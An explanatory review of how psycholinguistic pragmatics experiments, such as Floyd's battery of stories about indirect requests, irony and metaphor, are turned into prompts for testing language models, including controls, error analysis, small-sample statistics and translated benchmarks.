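# Human psycholinguistic experiments as tests of pragmatic understanding in language models: design choices and limits

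## Pragmatic experiments with people, and how a trial becomes a prompt

Pragmatics is the study of what speakers mean beyond what their words literally say. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have run many experiments on it since the early 2000s. Typically, a participant reads a short story, sees what one of the characters says, and then chooses an interpretation or judges the sentence. Much of this material is plain text, so researchers can give the same trials to a language model, and many now do, to test whether models grasp implied meaning. The scores are hard to interpret. A model, like a person, may answer wrongly because it missed the speaker's point, or because the wording of the question or the list of answers confused it. It may also answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the speaker.

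### Literal and intended meaning

In one such trial, a man called Nate is leaving the house when his wife points to a full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" The participant has to decide what she wants to convey. Her question is literally about Nate's plans, but most people take it as a request to take out the garbage. Sammy Floyd and colleagues wrote the item for experiments on people, and Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) tested models on it as part of a set of seven tasks in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*.

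Getting from the literal question to the request takes a pragmatic inference. The standard account of such inferences comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that conversation is usually cooperative. Listeners expect speakers to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as is needed. When an utterance seems to fall short of this, the listener looks for a further meaning that would make it cooperative. Grice called that meaning an implicature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes as something a hearer can work out from the way a thing was said. Nate's wife can see that he is leaving, so she has little reason to ask, and she is pointing at a bag. A request to take the bag with him would explain both the question and the gesture.

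The most studied implicature is a smaller affair. Katsos and Bishop (2011), in *Pragmatic tolerance*, illustrate it with a teacher, Jane, whose friend asks whether all her class failed a test. Jane replies, "Some of my class failed." The friend concludes that not all of them did, by reasoning roughly like this:

1. Jane could have said that all of them failed. That sentence would have been relevant, and more informative than the one she used.
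2. A cooperative speaker who believed the stronger sentence would have said it.
3. Jane marked the tests, so she knows whether it is true.
4. Therefore it is not true, and some of the class passed.

The third step is easy to overlook. If Jane had seen only half the results, her friend could conclude only that she could not vouch for "all".

Linguists call this a scalar implicature because "some" and "all" are a weaker and a stronger word on one scale, like "or" and "and", or "warm" and "hot". People draw the inference more often for some word pairs than for others, which is called scalar diversity. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, for instance, that the step from "warm" to "not hot" is weak and unreliable. The literal meaning of "some" does not include "not all". Jane's sentence would still be true if everyone had failed, and she could add "in fact,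 all of them did" without contradicting herself. Katsos and Bishop cite earlier experiments in which adults read "Some of John's friends are linguists" followed by one of two corrections. The adults found "in fact all of them are" considerably more coherent than "in fact none of them are", though less coherent than an ordinary continuation.

Grice also distinguished implicatures that a word carries in nearly every context, like the one from "some", from those that arise only in a particular situation. The request to Nate, for example, is implied only because the garbage bag is there. This distinction matters for current models.

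### What researchers ask people to do

Researchers rely on response measures, such as a tick in a box or a point on a scale, because they cannot observe interpretations. The field has settled on a handful of these measures.

In a truth-value judgement task, participants decide whether a sentence is true or false. The crucial sentences are true but underinformative, such as "Some elephants are mammals". All elephants are mammals, so the sentence is literally true, and a participant who answers "false" has presumably understood "some" as "some but not all". Researchers then report the share of "false" answers as the rate of implicatures. This step from answer to interpretation is a linking function, and Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019), in *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, complain that the field has relied on it for years with little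 discussion.

The inference task is more direct. Participants read what somebody said and answer yes or no to whether they would infer a second sentence from it. Geurts and Pouscoulous (2009), in *Embedded implicatures?!?*, suspected that this question inflates the rate of implicatures, since raising the possibility of "not all" makes it relevant when it might not have been before. They gave 29 Dutch students the sentence "Some of the B's are in the box on the left" in both formats. When asked whether the sentence implied that not all the B's were there, 62% said yes. When shown a picture with every B in the left-hand box and asked whether the sentence described it correctly, only 34% said no. The implicature counts as a "yes" in the first format and a "no" in the second, so a general bias toward "yes" could have produced the gap, but the same students got 97% of the filler questions in the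 picture task right, and half of those called for a "no". The experiment was small and used only one critical sentence.

Multiple-choice items, such as the Nate item, offer several readings. One option gives the intended meaning and one the literal meaning; the others are distractors, wrong answers that researchers write to attract a particular kind of mistake. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), 285 participants read short descriptions of a situation and chose among a pragmatic answer, a literal one and two distractors. With young children, researchers can use pictures instead of sentences.

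Rating tasks let participants give graded judgments. In *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*, Degen (2015) had people without linguistic training rate how strongly naturally occurring uses of "some" implied "not all". The study tested the assumption that this inference is highly regular and does not depend on context. A yes/no question about one invented sentence is badly suited to testing that assumption.

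### Competence and performance

When two tasks give different results for the same people, it helps to distinguish competence from performance. Competence is the ability itself, and performance is what someone does under particular test conditions. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and gives the example of a person who makes a mistake on an easy sum. The mistake does not show that the person cannot do arithmetic.

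Whether children seem to understand an implicature can depend on how they are asked to respond. Katsos and Bishop introduced 20 English children aged five and six to Mr. Caveman, a cartoon character who wanted to learn English. The children watched a mouse carry off all the carrots in a display, heard Mr. Caveman say that "the mouse picked up some of the carrots", and told him whether he was right or wrong. They rejected such underinformative answers only 29% of the time, while every adult objected. Earlier researchers had taken results like this to mean that children of that age cannot yet draw the implicature. Katsos and Bishop then ran the same stories with another 18 children and changed only the response, asking each child to award Mr. Caveman a small, big or huge strawberry instead of saying "right" or "wrong". Sixteen of the 18 consistently gave underinformative answers the middle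 strawberry, keeping the huge one for good answers and the small one for false ones. The other two gave underinformative answers the smallest strawberry.

The two experiments tested different children, which leaves some doubt about the comparison. *Why some children accept under-informative utterances* tested 75 Dutch-speaking children aged four to nine on both tasks, which removes most of that doubt. Half of those who accepted an utterance when they had two options marked it down when they had three, so the two-way test hid an ability in many of the children who failed it, but far from all. Katsos and Bishop themselves point out that a child may notice that Mr. Caveman said less than he could have without inferring "not all". Choosing the middle strawberry is therefore good evidence that a child noticed this, but weaker evidence that the child made the inference.

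An auxiliary task demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, list some that trip up children, such as having to remember several things at once, hold back a response, or understand the question, and argue that models face demands of their own. A model may therefore fail a test despite having the ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes the converse point that a high score does not establish competence if a shallow shortcut would have earned the same score.

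### Why researchers borrow human experiments

Researchers can test a model on items from human experiments instead of writing new questions or generating thousands with a program. Psychologists have already done the slow work on these items. Experts wrote the ones in Floyd's battery by hand, 20 to 40 for each task, and every wrong answer has a label that records why somebody might choose it. The labels separate errors that a score of right and wrong would count the same, such as answering that Nate's wife is curious about his plans, which fits the literal sentence but misses her request, and answering that she wants him to bring his friends over. Floyd and colleagues also gave the tests to 374 people, so Hu and colleagues could compare the models with people on each item, including the mistakes.

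Psychologists designed such items carefully for human readers, however, and a model trained on vast amounts of text may find cues they did not think to remove. Cong (2022), in *Psycholinguistic Diagnosis of Language Models' Commonsense Reasoning*, checked for one such cue. Each test pair had one pragmatically acceptable sentence and one odd one, and in 70% of the scalar implicature pairs, the nouns in the acceptable sentence were also more likely to occur together. A model could have used this to pick the right sentence without inferring "not all".

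Researchers have been treating models as participants for some time, and the early results concern systems that are now long out of date. Cong tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on 82 items from a reading experiment and 168 from a study of brain responses, and found that it performed mostly at chance. By 2024 there was enough work of this kind for Hagendorff and colleagues to review it under the name "machine psychology". GPT-3 had shown some of the reasoning biases found in people, and newer models largely did not, either because they reasoned better or because the well-known test questions were in their training text.

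### From trial to prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The text the model starts from is the prompt. In an experiment, the prompt has to replace the instruction sheet, the questionnaire and the person handing them out.

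After pretraining, a language model has learned only to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore put most models through instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. After this, the most likely continuation of an instruction is an attempt to carry it out. Hu and colleagues tested both kinds of model, including GPT-2, which had no instruction tuning, and Google's Flan-T5, which was tuned on about 1,800 tasks.

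This is how they turned the Nate item into a prompt.

| Line of the prompt | What it is |
|---|---|
| "Task:", then directions to read short stories about everyday situations, choose the best answer and work out what the character means | The instructions people read, almost word for word, with a keyword in front |
| "The answer options are 1, 2, 3, or 4." | New; people read a request to answer as quickly as possible here |
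| "Scenario:", then the story and the question about what the wife might mean | The human item, with a keyword in front |
| "Options:" | A keyword to introduce the answers |
| "1) She wants Nate to spend more time with the family." | Distractor (overlap with the words of the story) |
| "2) She wants to know Nate's plans." | Literal reading |
| "3) She wants Nate to take the garbage out." | Intended reading |
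| "4) She wants Nate to bring his friends over." | Distractor (loose association) |
| "Answer:" | The cue after which the model's next token counts as its choice |

The model sees only the left-hand column, not the labels in the right-hand column. It doesn't have to write anything. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the tokens "1", "2", "3" and "4" after the final cue and took the highest as the answer. Suppose a model gives "3" a probability of 0.40, "2" a probability of 0.30, "1" and "4" 0.05 each, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over the rest of its vocabulary. It scores a point because "3", the correct answer, has the highest probability of the four. This method is called label scoring, and it is one of several ways to get an answer from a model. With four options, the chance level is 25%. A model may also favour "1" whichever option is next to it, so Hu and colleagues made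 five versions of every item with the options in different orders.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, a stage that the 2022 set-up lacked, and the user can often set how long the reasoning runs. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an inference task on "some" in which they kept the model constant and varied only the amount of reasoning. A speaker says "Some boys play", and the model must say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes not all boys do. With full reasoning, the share of "not all" readings in Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, fell by 28 percentage points. Of 40 open models, 30 became more literal about "some", "or" or both, as did OpenAI's GPT-5, while four became less literal. But on a set of indirect answers, whose meaning depends on the conversation as it does with Nate's wife, the same Qwen model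 gained 17.5 points.

Psychologists have also varied people's thinking time. In several experiments, adults under time pressure accepted "Some elephants are mammals" more often, though other researchers dispute that the "not all" inference takes extra effort. If those experiments are right, time pressure makes people more literal, whereas most of these models become more literal when they reason at length. Qwen3-8B did show something like the human pattern when its reasoning was short. Capping its reasoning at 128 tokens raised its "not all" readings by 37 points over no reasoning, and they fell below the no-reasoning level only when the cap exceeded 512 tokens.

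## Seven tasks from a human test battery given to language models

The item about Nate belongs to a large battery of tests built by psychologists at MIT. Around 2015 two of them, Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson, wanted to know whether understanding implied meaning is one skill or several. Researchers often study such questions with brain scans, but these tasks did not suit a scanner, according to MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters*, so the team looked at how people differ from one another. If people who catch irony easily also tend to catch hints easily, the two abilities probably have something in common, and if skill with one does not predict skill with the other, they are probably separate.

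Olessia Jouravlev gathered existing tasks, wrote many new ones and led the first phase, in which 376 people from an online crowdsourcing platform each spent about eight hours on the battery. Sammy Floyd later ran a second phase with 400 others, for a total of 776.

Every participant had a score on every task, so the researchers could compute the correlation between scores on any two tasks across people, which gave 190 correlations for the twenty tasks. They then used exploratory factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that could have produced those correlations. They controlled for general cognitive ability because sharp or attentive people tend to do better at everything, which would make the tasks look more alike than they are.

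The researchers found three clusters of tasks. One depends on social conventions and includes indirect requests, irony and conversational implicatures. Another depends on intonation, the melody of speech, and the third on causal reasoning from knowledge of the world. The researchers named the clusters after seeing which tasks went together, as is usual with this method, and others might label them differently. The clusters themselves seem fairly reliable. According to the published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Interprets Sarcasm, Tone, and Hidden Meaning*, the second experiment largely reproduced them and was preregistered, meaning that the team fixed its plan in advance.

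PNAS published the study in December 2025 as *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*. Its abstract reports 20 tasks, while an earlier preprint, *A tripartite structure of pragmatic language abilities*, reports 18. Both describe the same 376 people and the same eight hours of testing, so the researchers probably changed only which tasks they counted. The materials are available under the name PragMega. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025), which translates part of them into Slovene, also reports 20 tasks, covering 11 phenomena in text, images and audio.

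The audio tasks cannot be converted into text prompts. Somebody who says "I wanted blue and black socks", with the stress on "black", implies that the listener forgot the black ones. The printed sentence has no stress, so the implication is lost. Putting the word in capitals would test whether a model knows a typographical habit instead. Any text version of the battery therefore omits one of the three separate abilities identified in the human data.

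### Borrowing the items

Hu's co-authors on the model study, the four people named above, had all worked on the battery. The team tested the models in October 2022, three years before the human results appeared in PNAS. Most of the borrowed items were therefore unpublished, which makes it less likely that the models' training data included the answers, although Jouravlev had taken some of the tasks from earlier work.

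An item that suits a study of individual differences may not suit a test of a model. The psychologists wrote the items partly to bring out differences between people, which an item that everyone gets right can't do. Some people will therefore miss some items, and a model that misses the same ones is making mistakes that people also make. Hu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "correct" answers are correct only by a norm, since people vary in how readily they use and understand non-literal language. The norm also depends on culture, since some of the tasks rest on Western habits of conversation. Jouravlev, whose native language is Russian, suspects that Russian speakers may handle indirect requests differently because they tend to be more direct.

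Hu and colleagues could not repeat the factor analysis either, because it needs hundreds of test takers and they had seven models. They compared average scores on each task instead. Averages show how hard a task is for a model, but not which abilities go together, which was the psychologists' question.

### The seven tasks

Hu and colleagues took seven written tasks from the battery and considered, for each, what a model might have learned from text that would help it answer. The table gives one example of each task, with their suggestions in the last column.

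| Task | Example | Intended answer | What a model might learn from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceits | Henry switches off the TV and picks up a textbook just before his mother asks what he has been doing. "Reading," he says. | He is trying to stay out of trouble for not studying. | Polite lies in stories often come with descriptions of what the characters feel. |
| Indirect speech | Nate's wife points at the garbage and asks if he is going out. | She would like him to take it with him. | Stories often go on to describe somebody carrying out the request. |
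| Irony | Two children fight in the back of a car. Their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." | He is tired of their arguing. | A cheerful remark clashes with an unpleasant scene. |
| Maxims | Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night. Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." | Jane would rather not talk about him. | The reply is off the topic, or unusually long or oddly phrased. |
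| Metaphor | Bob says of an investment company, "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts." | They buy stocks now in the hope of a later profit. | General knowledge links squirrels, saving and investment. |
| Humour | A woman buys a whole pie, and the shop attendant offers to cut it into four pieces or eight. | "Four pieces, please; I'm on a diet." | A punchline does not fit what came before it. |
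| Coherence | "Mary's exam was about to start. Her palms were sweaty." | The two sentences form a coherent story. | Most text in the training data is coherent. |

Grice's "maxims" are what listeners expect of a cooperative speaker. Jane breaks the maxim of relevance so openly that Leslie is bound to notice. In the humour task the participant picks an ending for a joke, and in the coherence task the participant decides whether two sentences belong together. Neither task has a speaker whose meaning the participant must work out.

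The squirrel item has five options, four of them wrong in different ways. One is the literal reading, that the company has hired squirrels. In another, the investors are human but enjoy nuts as much as squirrels do. A third is a mistaken figurative reading, that the investors dress and eat well. The last, that Bob is allergic to nuts, is unrelated to his remark. Three of these four mention nuts or squirrels, while the intended answer shares no content word with what Bob said, so a model that simply matched words would do badly here.

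The prompts and scoring followed the pattern of the Nate item. The human comparison used 374 people, presumably most of the battery's first sample, who took the tasks as part of an eight-hour session. The requests to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family, were sent within four minutes.

### Accuracy

The seven models were GPT-2, two versions of Flan-T5, two versions of Tk-Instruct, a small OpenAI model called text-ada-001, and text-davinci-002. The Tk-Instruct models had instruction tuning on about 1,600 tasks. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, but the other six ranged from 117 million to 11 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.

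| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Answers with the most probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | Not above chance | No clear preference |
| Flan-T5 (base) | 250 million | Not above chance | Literal |
| text-ada-001 | About 350 million | Not above chance | No clear preference |
| Tk-Instruct (3B) | 3 billion | Below Flan-T5 (XL) | Literal |
| Flan-T5 (XL) | 3 billion | Above chance on all seven tasks | Intended and literal |
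| Tk-Instruct (11B) | 11 billion | Above chance on all except maxims | Intended and literal |
| text-davinci-002 | Unpublished | Above chance on all seven tasks | Intended, then literal, as with people |

On some tasks the best models came close to the human score. Humour, irony and maxims were the hardest. Even text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline only 55% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five endings. Developers have long since replaced these models. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave 165 of the same items to Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, which averaged 97% over the seven tasks.

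Models with more than a billion parameters were much more accurate than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues call this a coarse effect, and the evidence supports no stronger claim, since the comparison has only three models on each side of that threshold. They excluded text-davinci-002 because nobody outside OpenAI knew its size. Flan-T5 (XL) beat Tk-Instruct (3B), which is equally large, so training mattered too.

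Hu and colleagues point out that in each of the three hardest tasks somebody does what the audience does not expect: a joke takes a turn, an ironic speaker states the opposite of what they believe, and Jane ignores a question. Perhaps the models had not learned certain social expectations, and so missed it when a speaker broke them. This is a guess made after the results were in, and it fits the tasks only loosely. Henry also breaks an expectation, that of truthfulness, yet deceits were not among the hardest tasks. The explanation might still hold, because Henry hopes his mother won't notice, whereas irony works only if the listener does. But the humour task also differs from the others in format, since it has no utterance to interpret, and some jokes depend on facts about the world. To get the pie joke, for example, one must know that cutting a pie into fewer pieces leaves the same amount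 of pie.

The human clusters do not explain the ranking either. Irony, indirect requests and conversational implicatures all belong to the social-conventions cluster, yet the models had more trouble with irony and maxims than with indirect speech. This is consistent with the human findings, because tasks cluster when the same people do well on them, even if one task is much harder than another.

### Wrong answers

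To compare mistakes, Hu and colleagues matched the share of people who chose each option against the probability that a model gave to that option's number. People mostly chose the intended answer, sometimes the literal one, and rarely a distractor. Text-davinci-002 showed a similar pattern but gave the literal answer more probability than people's choices did. Flan-T5 (XL) and Tk-Instruct (11B) also put most of their probability on the intended and literal answers, but in proportions less like the human ones.

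This analysis shows differences between models that the accuracy scores miss. Neither GPT-2 nor Flan-T5 (base) beat chance, but GPT-2 showed no preference among the options, as if it were guessing, while Flan-T5 (base) leaned towards the literal answer. A person who always takes speakers literally would score zero on these items, below chance, despite understanding more than a person who guesses at random.

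Hu and colleagues conclude that the larger models' errors probably do not come from misunderstanding basic sentence meaning, at least on these materials. Cao and colleagues suggest a rival explanation, that literal options attract models because they are close in meaning to the utterance. The distractors partly test this. In the item about Jane and the latte, the literal option is that she thinks the café's latte is the best in town. One distractor, that the man Leslie saw makes unbelievable lattes, repeats far more of the story's words, so a model simply drawn to repeated words should choose it. The larger models generally preferred literal answers to distractors of this type, so word overlap alone is unlikely to explain their errors, although a subtler similarity in meaning might.

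There were exceptions. On the metaphor items, text-davinci-002 and Flan-T5 (XL) preferred one wrong answer, that investors enjoy nuts as much as squirrels do, to another, that the company employs squirrels. In the first, the investors are at least people. When text-davinci-002 missed a punchline, it was much more likely to choose the slapstick ending, in which the attendant squirts whipped cream in the customer's face, than one of the unfunny endings. It seems to associate jokes with silly endings without identifying which silly ending completes the joke.

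### Removing the story

A model could answer a multiple-choice item without using the story if one option sounds like the kind of thing that is usually right. To check for this, Hu and colleagues deleted the stories from five of the tasks and kept only the utterance, the question and the options. They left out humour and coherence, where deleting the story would make no sense. They gave the shortened items to the three most accurate models and to 30 new participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who each answered 105 questions in about 20 minutes.

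The shortened irony item consists of a father saying "Oh, it is so pleasant here" and four explanations, including that he doesn't want to listen to his children argue and that the air conditioning is giving the family some needed cool. The air conditioning explanation is a distractor when the story is included, but it becomes a sensible answer when the story is removed, because there is then no reason to suppose that the father is being ironic. Accuracy on such an item should therefore fall without the story, and a model that kept its high score would be relying on cues it shouldn't use.

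Accuracy fell in much the same pattern for people and models. It fell most on irony, followed by deceits and maxims, and less on indirect speech and metaphor. Hu and colleagues had expected some tasks to rely on context more than others. "I am getting cold" is so familiar as a request that a listener needs little else to recognise it, which makes it more like Grice's implicatures that arise in nearly every context than like those that depend on the occasion. Metaphors seem to draw more on general knowledge than on the surrounding story. Bob's sentence, for example, already mentions both the investors and the squirrels.

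The control is reassuring for irony, since the models evidently used something in the story. A high score on the original indirect speech or metaphor items is weaker evidence that a model can work out a speaker's meaning from the situation, because both people and models could often answer without knowing the situation.

The control is imperfect because the answer options remained, and some of them contain parts of the missing story. In one deceit item, Dan brushes against his mother's vase, it breaks, and he tells her, "The dog knocked it over." Without the story, a participant still sees an option about Dan not wanting his mother to be angry with him for breaking the vase, which suggests who broke it. The drop for deceits therefore probably understates how much the story matters.

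### Scrambling the words

Hu and colleagues also made two scrambled versions of each item. In one they shuffled the sentences, and in the other they shuffled all the words of the scenario, including the speaker's utterance. They left the instructions, the final question and the options unchanged. After the word shuffle, Dan's story begins "to happened Dan", and "dog", "vase", "breaks" and "mother's" are scattered through it.

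When the text was shuffled, the three best models still performed reasonably well on most tasks, with a marked drop only on metaphor. This makes it harder to read the original scores as evidence of pragmatic inference. Working out why Dan blamed the dog seems to require knowing that he blamed it, and the shuffled text no longer states this. Hu and colleagues connect the result with earlier findings that models often rely more on the words in a passage than on how those words are put together.

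The researchers did not give the scrambled items to people. They expect that shuffled words would disrupt human performance, but a patient reader might well be able to reconstruct Dan's story, particularly with four complete sentences below it offering explanations. Without human scores, we can't tell whether the models handle scrambled text differently from people. Success on a scrambled item also does not prove that a model ignores word order when it is available.

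The two controls are more informative together. The models still handled metaphor without the story but did worse when the words were scrambled. This makes sense if the necessary information lies in the utterance, because deleting the story leaves Bob's sentence whole and shuffling breaks it up. Performance on irony fell most when the story was removed, yet the models coped when the words were out of order. They may have needed only the word "pleasant" in the same passage as "fighting". Hu and colleagues had listed this mismatch in sentiment as a possible cue, and a model could detect it without any idea of what the father wanted.

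### Easy and hard items

The last comparison concerned individual items. Some stories spell out a character's feelings, for example with a sentence like "Sarah becomes angry", and so make a non-literal reading easier to spot. If people and models use the same clues, they should find the same items easy. For each task and model, Hu and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the two sets of results:

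r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

hᵢ is the share of people who answered item i correctly, mᵢ is the average probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages over the task. A value of 1 means that hᵢ and mᵢ rise and fall together perfectly, and a value of 0 means that they are unrelated.

The larger models matched people better, and the correlations were strongest for indirect speech, irony, maxims and metaphor. Hu and colleagues offer this as preliminary evidence that people and models respond to similar linguistic cues. The correlations are weak evidence for this, though, because an item can be easy for reasons unrelated to those cues. If one item had three implausible distractors and another had three plausible ones, anybody would do better on the first, however they arrived at an answer. The tasks are also short, and with 20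 items a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate similarity between people and a model could go unnoticed.

### With or without theory of mind

Many psychologists think that pragmatic inference depends on "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and feel. The seven tasks are connected to this ability in several ways. Irony engages brain regions that also respond to standard theory-of-mind tests, and children's moral judgements about white lies are linked to their ability to follow what one person thinks another believes. Nautilus' *The 3 Ways We Read Between the Lines* (2025) reports that Fedorenko's group also associates the social-conventions cluster with reasoning about other minds. None of the seven models had a component designed to represent mental states, yet the best of them chose the intended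 meaning most of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest two possible explanations.

One explanation is that the models have nothing resembling theory of mind and answer from low-level cues in the text. The evidence available at the time gave this some support. Models did poorly on false-belief tasks, which test whether someone can keep track of a character's belief that the reader knows is mistaken, and small changes to the classic versions could make them answer wrongly. The scrambling result also fits this explanation. If it is right, some of what people do in conversation might also come from familiarity with patterns of language, without reasoning about minds.

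The other explanation is that the models acquired a rough, heuristic theory of mind as a by-product of learning to predict text. Stories, letters and arguments are full of people who want things, suspect each other and form mistaken beliefs, and keeping some track of these mental states should help a model predict what comes next. If so, the models represent something of what Dan wants, even though nobody designed them to. Hu and colleagues add that it would still be unclear whether the tasks require such representations. A model could have them and still answer from the cues.

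Both explanations predict the same answers, so the data do not show which is right. The psychologists did not design the items to require reasoning about mental states, and a model's choice among four options does not show how it reached that choice. Comparing the models doesn't settle the question either, because they differ in size, training data and training method all at once. Of the seven models, for example, only the two from OpenAI's GPT-3 line had learned from human feedback.

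Hu and colleagues call for new materials that vary the demand for mental-state reasoning while also testing language comprehension. Their vase item could be adapted so that Dan is in the garden when the vase falls, comes in to find the dog standing among the pieces, and tells his mother, "The dog knocked it over." This version keeps nearly all the wording that hints at a lie, including the broken vase, the dog and the mother's questions, but Dan now believes what he says, so the literal answer is correct. A model that has learned to associate broken vases and blamed dogs with lying would get the original story right and this one wrong.

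## Test items: new versions, new languages and answers that can be guessed

Researchers who borrow test items face a trade-off. The original items come with human answers, but there are few of them, they are mostly in English, and anyone can find them online. New versions avoid some of these problems but have no human answers. Rewriting the vase story takes a few minutes, but finding out how people understand the new version takes another experiment, and until someone runs it the researcher is guessing at the right answer.

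### What a score on 20 items can show

Many of the tasks in the battery have only 20 items, so each answer is worth 5 percentage points. Suppose a model gets 17 of 20 metaphor items right and scores 85%. If the psychologists had happened to write 20 other metaphor items, the model would probably have scored a little differently, and the standard error measures how differently. For an accuracy p on n items it is

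SE = √[p(1 − p) / n] = √[0.85 × 0.15 / 20] ≈ 0.08

or about 8 points. A 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 20 runs from roughly 64% to 95%. Even a perfect score is less conclusive than it looks. A model that gets nine out of ten such items right in the long run has a 12% chance of getting all 20.

Asking the same questions more often doesn't solve this. A model that misreads Bob's remark about squirrels will probably misread it in all five orders that Hu and colleagues used, so 20 items in five orders provide much less evidence than 100 different items. Cao and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics by treating all answers to one item as a single cluster.

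Small sets also make it hard to show that one model is better than another, because only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. Suppose that on a 20-item test, the first model gets five items right that the second gets wrong, and the reverse never happens. The first model is then 25 percentage points ahead. If the models were equally good, each of those five items would be equally likely to favor either model, and the chance of all five favoring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. This is above the usual 5% significance threshold, so the first model would need six such items, a lead of 30 points.

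Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so reducing it to 4 points takes 80 items per task. Experts write items slowly, so researchers may be tempted to have a language model write the rest.

### Human norms and the exact sentence

The difficulty is that human norms, people's recorded answers to each item, apply to the sentence those people read. Aparicio and Ronai (2025), in *Scalar implicature rates vary within and across adjectival scales*, measured how much changing one noun can matter. They began with 77 pairs of adjectives, such as "smart" and "brilliant", from published studies of scalar diversity. To check whether each pair formed a scale, they asked people whether sentences such as "Charlie is brilliant, but not smart" sounded contradictory. Only 48 pairs passed. "Nice" and "great" failed, perhaps because "nice" can also mean "kind", a sense that "great" lacks.

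For each remaining pair, Aparicio and Ronai needed one noun that suggests the stronger adjective and one that doesn't. They asked 100 people to name things likely to be brilliant, hilarious and so on, then chose a common answer and a rare one. For "brilliant" these were "scientist" and "employee". They dropped three more pairs because nobody supplied usable nouns, which left 45. Another 61 people rated how likely scientists and employees are to be brilliant. Finally, 71 people read a remark by Mary, such as "The employee is smart", and said whether they would conclude that Mary thinks the employee is not brilliant.

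People who expect scientists to be brilliant may hesitate to conclude that this one isn't, or they may find it telling that Mary avoided the word they expected. The first effect was larger on average. People drew the implicature less often when the stronger adjective was more likely for the noun. The correlation was moderate (−0.42) and accounts for about 18% of the variation in implicature rates.

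For some pairs, the noun made a large difference. With a neutral noun, 64% of participants took "warm" to imply "not hot", but only 16% did with a noun that suggests heat. A second experiment gave 61% and 24%. A table of norms could therefore list the same pair as a fairly strong implicature or a weak one, depending on the noun. Researchers can't correct for this with a general rule, because some pairs don't follow the average. For example, no participants concluded that the smart employee was not brilliant, but 12.5% concluded this about the smart scientist.

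The norm for a pair of words probably carries over to a new sentence as a rough rank, and much less reliably as a percentage. Aparicio and Ronai cite earlier work in which the ranking of pairs stayed much the same whether researchers tested each pair in two sentences, three or fifty. "Cheap" implied "not free" for about nine people in ten with either noun.

This matters for any large set of machine-written variants, such as the 6,000 items in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, for which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote 100 new sentences for each of 60 word pairs. If researchers count the implicature as correct in every sentence, they will mark a model wrong on some sentences where most people would answer as it did. For "warm" with a hot noun, 84% of people would be marked wrong too. Averaging over 100 sentences evens out the oddities of individual nouns, but the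 average still depends on which nouns the generating model tends to pick, and these may suggest the stronger adjective more often than the original nouns did.

Collecting norms for all the variants would be expensive, because 30 judgments on each of 6,000 sentences make 180,000 in total. A random sample of five sentences per pair would need only 9,000 judgments, or 50 from each of 180 people, and would show whether people treat the new sentences like the old ones.

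Less is known about the effects of editing stories. Changing Nate's name probably has no effect. If the garbage bag were only half full, people might hear a request less often, but nobody knows by how much.

### The same stories in Chinese, and scenes from television

Translation changes every sentence in a set. Cao and colleagues translated the borrowed items into Mandarin and added dialogue from other sources, so their benchmark, PILAPS, tests both how the items work in a new language and how models handle less tidy material. It has 943 items in each language.

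| Part | Items per language | Material | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | 165 | The seven tasks from the MIT battery | None collected |
| Brief dialogue | 718 | A question and an indirect reply that means yes or no, such as "I'm more of a night owl" | None collected |
| Extended dialogue | 60 | Scenes from *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese | Ten native speakers per language |

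A word-for-word translation can turn a pragmatic item into a test of whether the reader knows a foreign idiom, so Cao and colleagues adapted the items instead. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a Chinese version of every constructed item, with Chinese names and natural expressions. For metaphors, they also had to preserve the underlying comparison. Annotators rated the three versions, chose the best and revised it. When a second annotator rescored a sample, the two annotators' scores were within one point of each other 97% of the time, a lenient standard on a five-point scale. Only GPT-4o adapted the brief dialogues, with a human check.

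Five jokes depended on English puns, so the researchers dropped them from both language versions, leaving 20. This keeps the two sets comparable, but it also changes the task, because understanding puns is part of understanding jokes and both versions now contain only jokes that work in translation.

Annotators checked that each Chinese item still had its intended answer, but nobody gave the stories to Chinese speakers as a test, so it is unknown how many would choose that answer.

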